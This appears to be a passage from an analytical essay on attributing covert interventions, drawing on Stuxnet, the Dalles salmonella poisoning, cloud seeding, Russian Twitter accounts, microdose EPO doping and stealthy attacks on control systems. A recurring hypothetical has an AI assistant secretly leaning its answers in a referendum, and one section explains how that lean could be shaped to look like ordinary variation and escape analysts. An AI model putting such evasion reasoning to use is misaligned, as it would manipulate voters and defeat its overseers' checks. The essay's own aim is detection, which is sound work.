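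Iranian officials confirmed an attack but disagreed about the damage. The head of the country's atomic energy organisation said staff had stopped the virus before it harmed any equipment. A few days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Ralph Langner, a security specialist who spent years analyzing the code, also distinguishes what the attackers intended from what they achieved. He notes in *To kill a centrifuge* that nobody has published how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems recorded in the IAEA's reports from 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. The code shows that somebody acted. Together with the timing and the type of machine, it makes Stuxnet the best explanation for the 850 extra failures, but it doesn't show how many were due to sabotage and how many to bad parts.

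### An earlier attack within the ordinary breakage

In 2007, someone submitted an earlier version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files. No antivirus company understood what it was. This version attacked the valves that protect a cascade when a centrifuge crashes. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it worked as follows:

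1. In six of a module's 18 cascades, the code shut the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges.
2. Gas kept flowing into the other 54, and the pressure rose.
3. The attack ended after a fixed time or when certain conditions were met, one of which was a pressure of five times the normal value near the point where the gas entered.

At about that pressure, the gas can turn solid on the rotor wall, unbalance the rotor and wreck the machine. Meanwhile, according to Langner, the control room saw a loop of 21 seconds of normal readings recorded beforehand.

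In most of the scenarios the institute considered, such an attack would destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18%. The institute suggests that the attack could have damaged many machines while destroying too few to make the operators suspicious. This is a conjecture based on the code, but Langner reached a similar view independently. The code monitors the centrifuges closely and stops before a catastrophe. Hundreds of simultaneous failures would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. Langner concludes that the attackers chose to wear the centrifuges out gradually and make the engineers doubt their own competence.

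The institute also infers that the attackers wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the valve attack could, because they later switched to changing rotor speeds. The low damage may therefore have been a limitation of the method as well as a form of concealment.

It is unknown whether the valve attack destroyed anything. Up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase, although Iran had expected only occasional failures. That is close to the 18% the institute calculated, but incompetent operation could have caused as many crashes. Enrichment per centrifuge also fell sharply from late 2008 into early 2009, and the institute says a link with the malware is possible but unproven.

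The valve attack also casts doubt on the baseline. In 2010, Albright and colleagues cited a mid-2008 interview as evidence that Iran's centrifuges broke unusually often even without Stuxnet, which they believed had arrived later. According to the institute's 2013 account, the earlier version was apparently active by late 2007. If so, the breakage that analysts treated as normal may have included sabotage. When an intervention starts at the same time as the system, analysts have no unaffected period to use for comparison.

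Centrifuges at Natanz broke often, which also helped hide the attack. The plant's screens showed a working centrifuge as a green dot and an isolated one as a grey dot, and Langner found grey dots in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. Iran evidently saw no reason to hide them, so a few more would hardly have alarmed anyone.

Stuxnet was discovered because of how its later version spread. The earlier version resembled an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers, and someone had to install it or open an infected file. The later one copied itself from computer to computer, exploited several unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen digital certificates. This made it conspicuous to people who had no interest in centrifuges, and VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in 2010. It still contained the valve attack, but the attack was switched off.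 Langner argues that without the later version, the 2007 version might never have been discovered.

### The outbreak in The Dalles

In September 1984, people in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500, began to fall ill after eating in local restaurants. The cause was *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a bacterium that produces fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. Investigators eventually counted 751 cases. *Case Study III*, a training exercise from the US Centers for Disease Control, reports that the local health department had recorded eight samples of the bacterium from 1980 to 1983. The increase was obvious without a statistical test.

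The CDC's investigators described their preliminary findings in a letter of January 1985, which Weaver (1985) entered in the Congressional Record as part of *The Town That Was Poisoned/Centers for Disease Control*. The illness had come in two waves, which peaked on 15 and 24 September, and involved ten restaurants. Inspectors tested the water and traced the food back to its suppliers, but found no supplier that all ten restaurants shared. They also visited a dairy that washed its pails in pond water and a farm near a trailer court with faulty septic tanks, and found no salmonella at either.

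The investigators narrowed the source down to salad bars. At one restaurant, all seven hotel guests who became ill had eaten from the salad bar, compared with 17 of the 42 who stayed well. The restaurant with the most cases delivered everything on its menu except salad. More than 120 people ate its deliveries, and none became ill unless they had also been exposed at an affected restaurant. On 25 September, the health department advised restaurants to close their salad bars, and new cases then fell abruptly.

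The investigators concluded that food handlers "may have contaminated the salad bars" with the bacteria. Of the 325 employees at the ten restaurants, 66 tested positive. Eight of the restaurants had confirmed cases among customers only in the second wave, which began on 22 September. At seven of these eight, at least one employee had fallen ill by 20 September. The investigators reported no epidemiological evidence of deliberate contamination.

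The food-handler explanation fitted the dates, but it didn't explain who or what had infected staff at ten restaurants within a few weeks. According to the letter, the sources of the employees' infections "remain obscure". Sick employees were also weak evidence for that explanation, because staff who ate from a poisoned salad bar would have become ill too.

Some residents suspected followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune on a ranch in the county. The commune was in a dispute over land use and hoped to influence the election of county commissioners that November. It had already bused in hundreds of homeless people to register them as voters. Health officials heard rumours and a few specific allegations about people's behaviour around the salad bars. They asked restaurant managers about disgruntled employees but learned nothing useful. After more than six weeks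 in the field, they could neither prove nor rule out a deliberate act.

Jim Weaver, the local congressman, accused the commune in the House of Representatives in February 1985, contradicting the CDC. Food Safety News reports that he had received daily printouts from the investigation. He turned out to be right, but he and the CDC had much the same evidence about the outbreak, and it could not settle their disagreement.

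The proof came from a criminal investigation of the commune for wiretapping and immigration fraud. About a year after the outbreak, informants inside the commune told the FBI and other officers that members had been contaminating salad bars since August 1984 to influence the election. In October 1985, the director of the state's public health laboratory went with officers to the compound and found a vial of dried *Salmonella* Typhimurium. Tests showed that it was identical to the outbreak strain. Two members, a nurse and the leader's secretary, were later convicted.

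The informants established who had acted, and the vial connected the act to the illness. The strain could be identified from the patients' samples from the beginning, but investigators couldn't use it to identify a culprit until they had something to compare it with. There is no equivalent evidence for Natanz, because nobody has published evidence of a broken rotor with marks that only Stuxnet could have left.

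In 1997, four of the five people who had signed the letter co-wrote a full account, *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues). Their outbreak data were still as compatible with careless food handling as before, but they had learned of the intentional contamination from another source.

The illness was a means to an end, like the leaning answers in the imagined referendum. The commune wanted to change an election result, and the 751 cases of food poisoning do not show that it changed any votes.

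### Seeding clouds in Wyoming and Idaho

Cloud seeding is done openly, but its effect can be hard to detect even when every detail of the act is known. Aircraft or ground-based generators release silver iodide into clouds that contain liquid water below its freezing point. Ice crystals form around the particles, grow and fall as snow.

Researchers in Wyoming ran a randomised crossover trial over two mountain ranges from 2008 to 2013, with each range sometimes receiving the treatment and sometimes serving as the comparison. They installed three snow gauges at each measuring site in case of faults, and used further gauges to adjust for natural differences in snowfall. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) reports the result from 118 separate comparisons of the ranges. The p-value was 0.28, so chance could easily explain the difference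 in snowfall.

The same article gives a second estimate, from computer simulations of the weather with and without seeding. Seeding increased precipitation by 5% on average, and by 3% to 7% in the middle half of the simulations. Only about 30% of the year's precipitation came from clouds suitable for seeding, so a 5% increase amounts to about 1.5% of the annual total. The corresponding estimate from the trial was 1%.

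The two estimates are compatible, because the trial was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. An increase of 1% in the annual total corresponds to about 3% in the seeded clouds. For an estimate of 3% to have a p-value of 0.28, its standard error must be about 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. A trial that imprecise would detect a true increase of 5% between a fifth and half of the time. By the sample-size rule used earlier for elections, an 80% chance of detecting it would take very roughly 280 to 950 units. The Wyoming team needed six years to collect 118, so at that rate the trial would have had to run for 14 to 49 years.

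The simulations do not have this problem, since a computer can run the same storm with and without seeding. But their results are reliable only if the model correctly represents how silver iodide produces snow, which the trial was partly meant to test.

In January 2017, researchers in Idaho observed the effect directly. An aircraft released silver iodide as it flew back and forth across the wind on tracks about 50 kilometres long. On three days, ground radar showed bands of snow that matched the tracks and drifted downwind from them. Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, removed the natural echoes from the radar images and used the rest to estimate how much snow the seeding had produced. The totals ranged from about 120,000 cubic metres of water after 20 minutes of seeding to 340,000 after 24 minutes on another day.

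The same snow was barely measurable on the ground. The clearest reading came on 20 January, when a gauge recorded 0.28 millimetres as the bands passed over and nothing before or afterwards. On 19 January, one gauge showed an increase of 0.05 millimetres, which is less than its measurement error of 0.1 millimetres. On 31 January, one of two gauges at the same site recorded a distinct increase as the bands passed over, while the other showed no noticeable change. An analyst with only these gauges would have had little to report. Friedrich and colleagues knew from the radar when each band would arrive, and therefore which minutes to examine.

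The signs of seeding were unmistakable on the radar images because natural snowfall on the three days was absent or light, at less than about 1 millimetre an hour. When more natural snow was falling, the radar showed no clear sign of seeding. Some natural echoes on 31 January were about as strong as the seeded bands, and the bands would have been very hard to pick out among many such echoes. The radar images cannot show whether seeding produces more, less or the same amount of extra snow in those conditions.

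Friedrich and colleagues also acknowledge that the seeded clouds might have produced some snow anyway. They consider this a small problem because nearby unseeded clouds produced much less. Their study is good evidence that seeding made snow on three days, but it does not show how much seeding adds over a winter, which is what the Wyoming trial tried to measure and what a water company would want to know.

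### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential election. Twitter later identified many of these accounts and published their posts. American investigators agreed that the campaign was meant to help Donald Trump and deepen political divisions. We therefore know what was done, who did it and much of what they posted.

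Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues looked for an effect in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), using a survey of 1,496 Twitter users. The polling company YouGov asked them about candidates and issues in April 2016, before the parties had chosen their nominees, and again in late October. After the election it asked whether and how they had voted. The researchers then collected every post made in the eight months before the election by the accounts these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched for posts from the Russian accounts. This let them test whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more than others.

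Most respondents saw hardly any posts from the Russian accounts. One per cent of them, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

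Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. Because this does not prove that there was no effect, they also tested how large an effect the data could exclude. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could reject a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. In their model, the estimated difference in votes between the exposure people had and no exposure was 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

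The interval describes Twitter users, who made up about 21% of adults. If they made up the same share of voters in every state, a shift of 0.78 points among them would raise Trump's share of the vote by about 0.16 points. Even if all of those votes came from Hillary Clinton, his lead over her would grow by only about 0.33 points. That is more than his margin of about 0.23 points in Michigan, but less than half his margins in Pennsylvania (0.72) and Wisconsin (0.77). Clinton would still have lost the presidency if she had also won Michigan.

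Smaller effects remain possible, because the width of the interval implies that the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true shift of 1 point among Twitter users. Exposure was not random, so whatever led people to follow accounts that passed on Russian posts could also have affected how their opinions changed. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes fixed differences such as upbringing, but not influences that arose during the campaign. The researchers also knew only which posts had appeared in a person's feed, not which ones the person had read.

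The result is also limited because most of the heavily exposed people already preferred Trump in April and so could not switch to him. In the main analysis, these people could count only as unchanged or as a loss for Trump, which may help explain why the estimate was slightly negative. Eady and colleagues got equivalent results when they took people's original preferences into account, but that does not show how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The researchers note that the relationship might have been different if the exposure had reached other people.

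The study by Eady and colleagues does not cover other platforms, the hacking and leaking of politicians' emails, or people's reactions to the news of the campaign. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked, because this belief damaged trust in elections. That effect would depend on people discovering the campaign, so an operator who wanted it would have had little reason to stay hidden.

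### fast16

The fast16 malware dates from about 2005, two years before anyone submitted the first known version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, but researchers didn't publish an analysis of it until April 2026. Its makers designed it to corrupt engineering calculations, but nobody has established what effects it had.

Malware that corrupts calculations is harder to link to its effects than malware that breaks centrifuges. If software returns a plausible but wrong figure for the strength of a part, the error may appear years later as a failed test or an abandoned design, which are common setbacks in any engineering project. To show that the malware had caused one, an investigator would need to know which computers it had infected, find the original inputs, repeat the calculation on a clean machine and trace the wrong figure into something that somebody built. After two decades, much of the evidence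 needed to do this may no longer exist.

### Where each case stands

The two-by-two table sorts cases by what observers know about traces and outcome shifts, so a case can move to another cell even if the events stay the same.

| Case | First position | Later position | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2009–10 | Shift only | Trace and shift; link probable | An antivirus company found the later version of Stuxnet |
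| Natanz, from 2007 | High breakage, but no recognised trace or shift | Trace; shift uncertain | The discovery of the later version led researchers to the earlier one |
| The Dalles | Shift only | Trace and shift; link proven | Informants, and a vial with the same strain |
| Wyoming | Trace only | Trace only | Nothing; the trial was too small |
| Idaho, quiet weather | Trace, with faint gauge readings | Trace and shift; link clear | Radar images that matched the flight tracks |
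| Idaho, heavier snow | Trace only | Trace only | Nothing; natural snow masked any effect |
| Internet Research Agency | Neither | Trace; no shift found in the survey | Twitter and investigators identified the accounts |
| fast16 | Neither | Trace only | Researchers analysed the code |

Whether the Internet Research Agency's campaign counts as a trace without an effect depends on which outcome people look at. Those who looked at Trump's victory saw both a trace of the campaign and a surprising result, and many assumed that the campaign explained the result. Eady and colleagues looked at the opinions and votes of people whose exposure they could measure, and found no shift.

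Counting more broken centrifuges at Natanz or more sick customers in The Dalles would not have revealed the sabotage or the poisoning. An antivirus company discovered the first and officers investigating immigration fraud discovered the second, both while looking for something else. In the cloud-seeding studies, researchers already knew the clouds had been seeded, and progress depended on a better way of measuring the effect.

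Each of these cases eventually came to light, so they are not a fair sample of covert interventions. Interventions that left neither a recognised trace nor a visible effect cannot appear in such a table, and nobody knows how many there have been. Before 2010, both versions of Stuxnet would have been missing from it or would have appeared only as an unexplained run of broken machines.

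## When can an outcome be traced back to its cause?

At Natanz and in The Dalles, investigators had several plausible causes and couldn't reliably choose between them until somebody found a trace. Analysts can sometimes identify the cause without a trace by measuring many outcomes at once and looking for a combination of changes that only one suspected cause would produce. If they control who receives an intervention, they can create such a combination themselves.

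### Fingerprints in the atmosphere

Either greenhouse gases or a more active sun could warm the air near the ground, but their effects differ higher up. Extra carbon dioxide warms the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cools the stratosphere above it. If the sun alone had warmed the troposphere, the upper stratosphere should have warmed too, according to *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023). Manabe and Wetherald predicted the carbon dioxide pattern from a simple climate model in 1967, long before there were satellite data to check it. Between 1986 and 2022, the air warmed by 0.8°C at a height of about 3 kilometres, but cooled by 0.6°C at about 19 kilometres and by 2.2°C at about 45 kilometres.

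Climate scientists use regression to test whether observations match such a pattern. The standard version, optimal fingerprinting, appears in lecture slides by Zwiers (2017), *Detection and attribution of long-term change (“trend” detection)*, and in a recent refinement by Li and Li (2026), *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*. It works as follows:

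1. Simulate the effect of each suspected cause separately, for example greenhouse gases in some runs and volcanoes and the sun in others. The average over many runs gives a list of expected changes, x, with one number for each place and period.
2. Arrange the observations in a list of the same form, y.
3. Simulate the climate with no outside influence, to learn how much each number varies naturally and which numbers vary together. The covariance matrix Σ records both.
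4. Find a scaling factor β for each cause, so that the expected changes, multiplied by their factors and added up, come as close as possible to y. A mismatch counts for less where natural variation is large.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each factor. If it excludes zero, the scientists have detected that cause's influence. If it includes one, the response is consistent with the size the simulations predicted, which supports attribution.
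6. Check that whatever the patterns leave unexplained looks like natural variation.

For a single cause, the estimate and its signal-to-noise ratio are

β = xᵀΣ⁻¹y / xᵀΣ⁻¹x and S/N = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

The simulations have to get the shape of a response right, but not its size, because the scaling factor corrects errors in size. Zwiers also lists the assumptions that scientists have identified all the important causes and that the effects of those causes add together. Scientists can never be certain of the first assumption. The IPCC's *The Meaning of Detection and Attribution* calls attribution "inherently open-ended" because nobody can predict which alternative explanations people will propose later.

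Natural variation is also hard to estimate. In one of Zwiers's examples, the observations are 275 numbers covering 110 years. A full estimate of how they vary together would require more than 275 simulated periods of that length, or over 30,000 years of simulation. Scientists therefore use approximations, and Li and Li note that the resulting confidence intervals tend to be too narrow.

Santer and colleagues used a simpler method. They measured how closely the temperature changes resembled the predicted pattern and calculated the trend in that resemblance. They then divided it by the usual size of such trends in 4,050 years of simulations without outside influences. A ratio above 3 is unlikely to come from natural variability alone. For 1986 to 2022, the ratios were:

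| Layers in the comparison | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Two in the troposphere | 4.6 to 6.6 |
| The same two and the lower stratosphere | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| All of these and three higher layers | 37.3 to 38.7 |

The three higher layers helped so much because they cooled a lot and naturally vary little. Their natural variation also has a different pattern from the cooling, with some latitudes warming while others cool. The models would have to underestimate this variation more than tenfold to overturn the result. On their own, these layers gave a ratio of 49.3, higher than the ratio for all six layers together. With ideal weights, extra measurements can't reduce the ratio, so the simpler method probably gave the noisier lower layers too much weight.

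The stratosphere cooled significantly more in the models than in reality, but in both, it cooled while the air below it warmed. A review by the US Department of Energy disputed that the models agree with satellite data. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) call that claim factually incorrect in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*.

A measure with little natural variation can also reveal a cause much earlier. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues imagined that scientists of that period had modern instruments. According to the American broadcaster KEYT, those scientists could have identified human-caused cooling of the stratosphere within 25 years of starting in 1860, although carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899.

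### Adding a second measure to the referendum

In the imagined referendum, a 1-point lean in a result that varies by 3 points has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.33. A second measure could be the difference in results between districts where many voters ask the assistant and districts where few do.

Suppose the country has 144 districts of equal size. In half of them 25% of voters ask the assistant, and in the other half 15% do. A lean that moves its users by 5 points raises the Yes share by 1.25 points in the first half and 0.75 in the second. The national Yes share therefore rises by 1 point, and the lean adds a gap of 0.5 points between the halves. A scandal that moves every district equally does not affect the gap. If district results vary independently around the national swing with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/72), or 0.5 points.

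When the measures are uncorrelated, dividing each measure's expected shift by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root gives the signal-to-noise ratio.

- National result alone: 1/3 = 0.33
- National result and gap: √((1/3)² + (0.5/0.5)²) = 1.05

Evidence grows with the square of this ratio, so the second measure provides ten times as much evidence. By the earlier sample-size rule, the analyst now needs about six elections instead of 56. After a single election, the chance of detecting the lean at a 5% false alarm rate rises from about 10% to 28%.

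The gap also helps rule out other causes. If a scandal moved every district by the same unknown amount, a regression that includes both the scandal and the lean has to estimate the lean from the gap alone, but the ratio falls only from 1.05 to 1.

Young voters are a more difficult problem. They may be more common in districts where many people use the assistant, and they may have turned towards Yes for their own reasons. If their shift produced half as large a gap per point of national swing as the lean does, the ratio for the lean would fall to 0.28, and the analyst would need about 80 elections. If it produced an equally large gap, no number of elections would be enough. Zwiers similarly points out that regression in climate research can't separate causes whose patterns have the same shape.

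### Moving only what already varies

An intervention of a given size has the lowest signal-to-noise ratio when it shifts the measures in the direction in which they naturally vary most. In the referendum, the ratio is 0.33 for a 1-point shift in the national result and 2 for a 1-point shift in the gap.

Someone who only wants to change the national result doesn't need the gap between districts and could try to avoid it. If the assistant moved its users by 4 points in districts where 25% of voters use it and by 6.7 points in districts where 15% do, every district would shift by 1 point. The ratio would fall back to 0.33, and the shift would look exactly like the effect of a scandal.

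A covert actor, unlike carbon dioxide, can adapt to the measurements. To do so, it needs to know which measures the analyst will use, how they normally vary and how to control the side effects. Controlling the side effects may also leave a new trace. Here the assistant would have to give different answers in different districts, and two people could discover this by comparing answers across districts.

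### Words that spread after ChatGPT

Scientists often don't disclose that a language model helped write their papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, Gonzalez-Marquez and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such help is by adapting the method for counting excess deaths in a pandemic. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of biomedical abstracts that would contain it in 2024. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, whereas no word had exceeded its prediction by even 1 point in any year from 2013 to 2019.

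Vocabulary also changes for other reasons. Covid produced as many as 190 excess words in a single year, compared with 454 in 2024. But the Covid words were almost all about content, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were almost all about style, and most of those were verbs, such as "delve". A new disease gives scientists new things to write about, but no particular reason to change their style.

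Kobak and colleagues chose their marker words because those words had become more common, which is weaker evidence than a pattern predicted in advance. However, another research team had already found that four of these words, "pivotal", "intricate", "showcasing" and "realm", were typical of text written by language models.

The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than predicted. For a separate list of ten common words, the difference was 13.4 points. The researchers concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The true figure is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

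Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain another reason why the estimate is too low. Some abstracts that a model edited would have contained a marker word anyway. Let q be the observed share of papers with a marker, p the share expected without language models, and m the share among papers that a model helped write. If β is the fraction of papers with such help, then

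q = (1 − β)p + βm, and since m cannot exceed 1, β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the study's abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The difference is 17 percentage points, but the formula gives at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Combining many marker words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers that month.

The counterfactual in this estimate is a trend from 2018 to 2022, extended to 2025, and it becomes less reliable every year. People may adopt words from language models in their own writing, which would inflate the estimate, or avoid words that have become suspicious, which would reduce it. Holzwarth and colleagues believe both effects are smaller than the effect of direct editing, and surveys of scientists give broadly similar figures.

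Counting marker words can't identify which abstracts a model edited, and it misses authors who remove those words. Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had edited at least about 5% of abstracts from Britain and 20% of those from China and South Korea, but British authors may use language models just as often and be better at deleting phrases that sound unnatural.

### Small doses and the biological passport

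Athletes who dope can adapt to what testers measure. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, and traces of an injection soon disappear. Since 2009, testers have therefore used the Athlete Biological Passport to look for the effects of doping on an athlete's blood instead of the substance. They repeatedly measure haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and reticulocytes, or young red blood cells. According to *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples*, software calculates an expected range for each athlete from population data and the athlete's own earlier results.

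*Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) shows how an athlete's first reading changes the range expected for the second. If the population average is 148 grams of haemoglobin per litre, the software expects a new athlete's first reading to be between 124 and 172. If that reading is 134, the software expects the second to be between 121 and 156. A second reading of 160 would therefore be abnormal for this athlete, even though it would be normal as a new athlete's first reading.

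The passport also uses the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin and reticulocyte measures in one number. EPO injections raise the number of reticulocytes, which falls once the injections stop. High haemoglobin with few reticulocytes may therefore mean that an athlete has recently stopped taking EPO.

To test the passport, Ashenden and colleagues injected ten healthy men who trained regularly with small doses of EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. They raised the doses gradually and used blood tests to avoid large changes in reticulocytes. The men's total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, as much as two bags of reinfused blood would add. The software checked one sample a month and flagged nobody during the treatment. Its only flag was a false positive for one man before his first injection.

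The small doses raised the concentration of haemoglobin, which the passport measures, by only about 6%, from 155 to 164 grams per litre. Natural changes can be larger. In professional cyclists, the concentration fell by 11.5% during the Tour de France because exercise had increased the volume of their blood. The men's reticulocytes barely changed, from 0.63% of red cells before the treatment to 0.66% at the end.

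With only ten men, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 26%. The study had no untreated group, and the increase in total haemoglobin was not statistically significant. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* also notes that the researchers took no samples after the injections stopped, when reticulocytes normally fall.

The passport can work well when doses are larger. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports that the passport identified 91.3% of the people who received EPO in a placebo-controlled trial, and that this share might fall with smaller doses and less well-timed samples. The passport has led to findings of more than 180 doping violations and may have persuaded athletes to dope less heavily, according to *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*.

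Testers can look for small doses of EPO by adding another measurement. Loria, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *The use of RNA‐based 5'‐aminolevulinate synthase 2 biomarkers in dried blood spots*, found that certain RNA molecules reveal such doses. The same molecules distinguish EPO from exposure to low oxygen, which matters because legitimate altitude training can also cause unusual blood values.

### Varying the intervention on purpose

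Someone who controls an intervention can decide who receives it, when, and how strongly, so they do not have to predict its pattern. In the regression, this schedule becomes the list of expected changes. If the schedule is random, a scandal or a change in public mood can match it only by chance. The flights in Idaho worked similarly, since natural snow was unlikely to fall in bands that followed the aircraft's tracks.

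The simplest design is a held-out group, a few randomly chosen users who don't get the change. The difference between them and everyone else gives the average effect. To detect a 5-point shift, the company could hold out about 690 people and compare them with 6,200 others. By keeping the group for several months, it could also find out whether the effect lasts.

Assigning whole regions at random also avoids a limit of the placebo test, which can't give a p-value below 10% when only one region in ten is treated. If the company draws five of the ten regions at random, there are 252 possible draws, so the minimum p-value is 0.4%.

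In a staggered rollout, every region eventually receives the new version, but at different times and in random order. Regions that are still waiting serve as the comparison. The design shows the effect of receiving the version earlier and how that effect develops over time. A national scandal affects all regions in the same week, whereas the effect of a lean follows the rollout. This works for weekly polls, but not for a referendum held after every region has switched.

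Analysts can misjudge the lean's effect if they use regions that have already switched as the comparison. Suppose the lean adds 1 point in its first month and another in its second. If one region is in its second month while another is in its first, both gain 1 point that month, and comparing them suggests that the lean has no effect. Comparing each with regions that have not yet switched avoids the error.

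Companies often release software gradually for technical reasons, which can create an unplanned experiment. But if engineers start with the largest cities, the effect of the new version is hard to separate from whatever else is happening there. Outsiders also need the release date for each region, which they can get only if the company kept it and is willing or obliged to share it. Occasionally outsiders can vary exposure themselves, as researchers did when they assigned X users to different feeds.

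A dose-response comparison varies the strength of the intervention. The company might randomly give users answers with no lean, half the lean or the full lean, and measure how much the Yes share changes at each step. This works even when nobody is completely unexposed. At least three levels are useful because the response may not be a straight line. If users notice the full lean and react against it, half the lean could move more votes, and comparing only no lean with the full lean could miss the effect. The districts with 25% and 15% usage also provide a dose-response comparison, but nobody assigned their usage at random, so a swing among young voters could produce the same pattern.

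All three designs become less reliable when the intervention affects people who did not receive it. Suppose leaning answers move users by 5 points, and these users then move their friends in the held-out group by 2 points. The measured difference is 3 points, so the company underestimates the effect by 40%. With two equal groups, it would need about 3,400 people in each to detect this difference, instead of 1,240. The company could also overestimate the effect. If angry No campaigners respond to the leaning answers and move the held-out group 1 point towards No, the measured difference is 6 points.

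In a staggered rollout, arguments can spread to regions where the intervention hasn't started yet, so the shift there begins too early and the intervention seems to have little effect when it does start. In a dose-response comparison, people who received weak doses talk to people who received strong ones, which makes the response look flatter than it is.

Assigning whole towns instead of individuals reduces the problem, because most conversations stay within a town, but it leaves far fewer independent units to compare. The company could also measure the spillover by giving leaning answers to half the users in some towns and to none in others. Comparing untreated people in the two kinds of town would show how far the arguments had spread.

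Comparing towns cannot measure an effect that reaches all of them equally, such as when national newspapers repeat what the assistant said. That part of the effect appears only in the national result.

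## How does the attribution gap change what a covert actor can achieve?

A covert actor who knows about these tests can plan around them. A watcher may find a trace of the act, notice that the outcome has changed, or work out why it changed. Each possibility limits how much leverage the actor can use, so what the actor can achieve depends on which limit they reach first.

### When the watcher sees everything that matters

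Suppose a computer tosses a million fair coins, and a player wins if more than half come up heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of about 500. An actor biases the coins slightly, while a watcher records every toss. The actor can add 100 heads on average, a trace of 0.2 standard deviations, and still keep the watcher's advantage over guessing within the limit of 0.1 used earlier. The trace and the outcome are the same count with the same noise, so the outcome also shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, which raises the player's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%.

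Biasing the coins more cleverly would hardly help. If the best test's advantage is at most 0.1, the intervention can't raise the probability of any event in the data, including winning, by more than 10 percentage points. The same limit applies to every outcome that depends on the intervention only through data the watcher sees.

In control engineering, *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) derives a related limit for an attacker who replaces the commands that a controller sends to a machine. The controller uses a Kalman filter, a standard method, to predict each measurement from the earlier ones. Without an attack, its prediction errors are pure noise. The attacker's stealth level, ε, is the largest long-run KL divergence per measurement that the attack may cause, so a smaller ε means a stealthier attack.

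For a machine with one measured output, the extra error d that the attack can cause in the controller's predictions is at most the solution of

d − ln(1 + d) = 2ε,

where d is a fraction of the ordinary variance of the prediction errors. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can add about 21% to that variance. With ε = 0.0001, the figure is about 2%, so leaving a hundredth of the evidence costs the attacker only nine-tenths of the damage. At ε = 0 the attacker can do no damage at all. The bound holds whatever test the controller uses, although it assumes a linear system with normally distributed noise.

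Bai and colleagues measure harm as error in the controller's estimates. The attack that reaches their bound adds random noise, which makes the estimates worse but doesn't steer the machine towards a state the attacker has chosen. Adding noise is therefore not enough for someone who wants a particular side to win.

### Gain comes from what the watcher misses

Gain is the outcome shift an actor gets per unit of trace, with each measured in standard deviations of its ordinary variation. In the coin game, the gain is 1. An actor can achieve a much higher gain only if the outcome depends on something the watcher measures poorly or not at all.

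*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with seven connected water tanks. The operator wants to keep the level in tank 6 constant but measures only tank 1. An attacker alters the pump commands in a rapidly changing pattern, which keeps the disturbance in tank 1 below the alarm threshold while the level in tank 6 moves far from its target.

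Their review also shows that there is no general limit on the harm an attacker can do undetected. If a process is unstable, an attacker may be able to cause unlimited estimation error without raising an alarm. An attacker who can alter both the commands and the measurements, and who knows the system exactly, can evade every test.

Most studies in the review assume that the attacker knows the machine, the controller, the detector and the alarm threshold. Anand and colleagues call this a useful worst case, since real attackers may know only part of the system or nothing about it. An attacker with a poor model of the system must either leave a margin for error, which reduces the damage, or risk an alarm.

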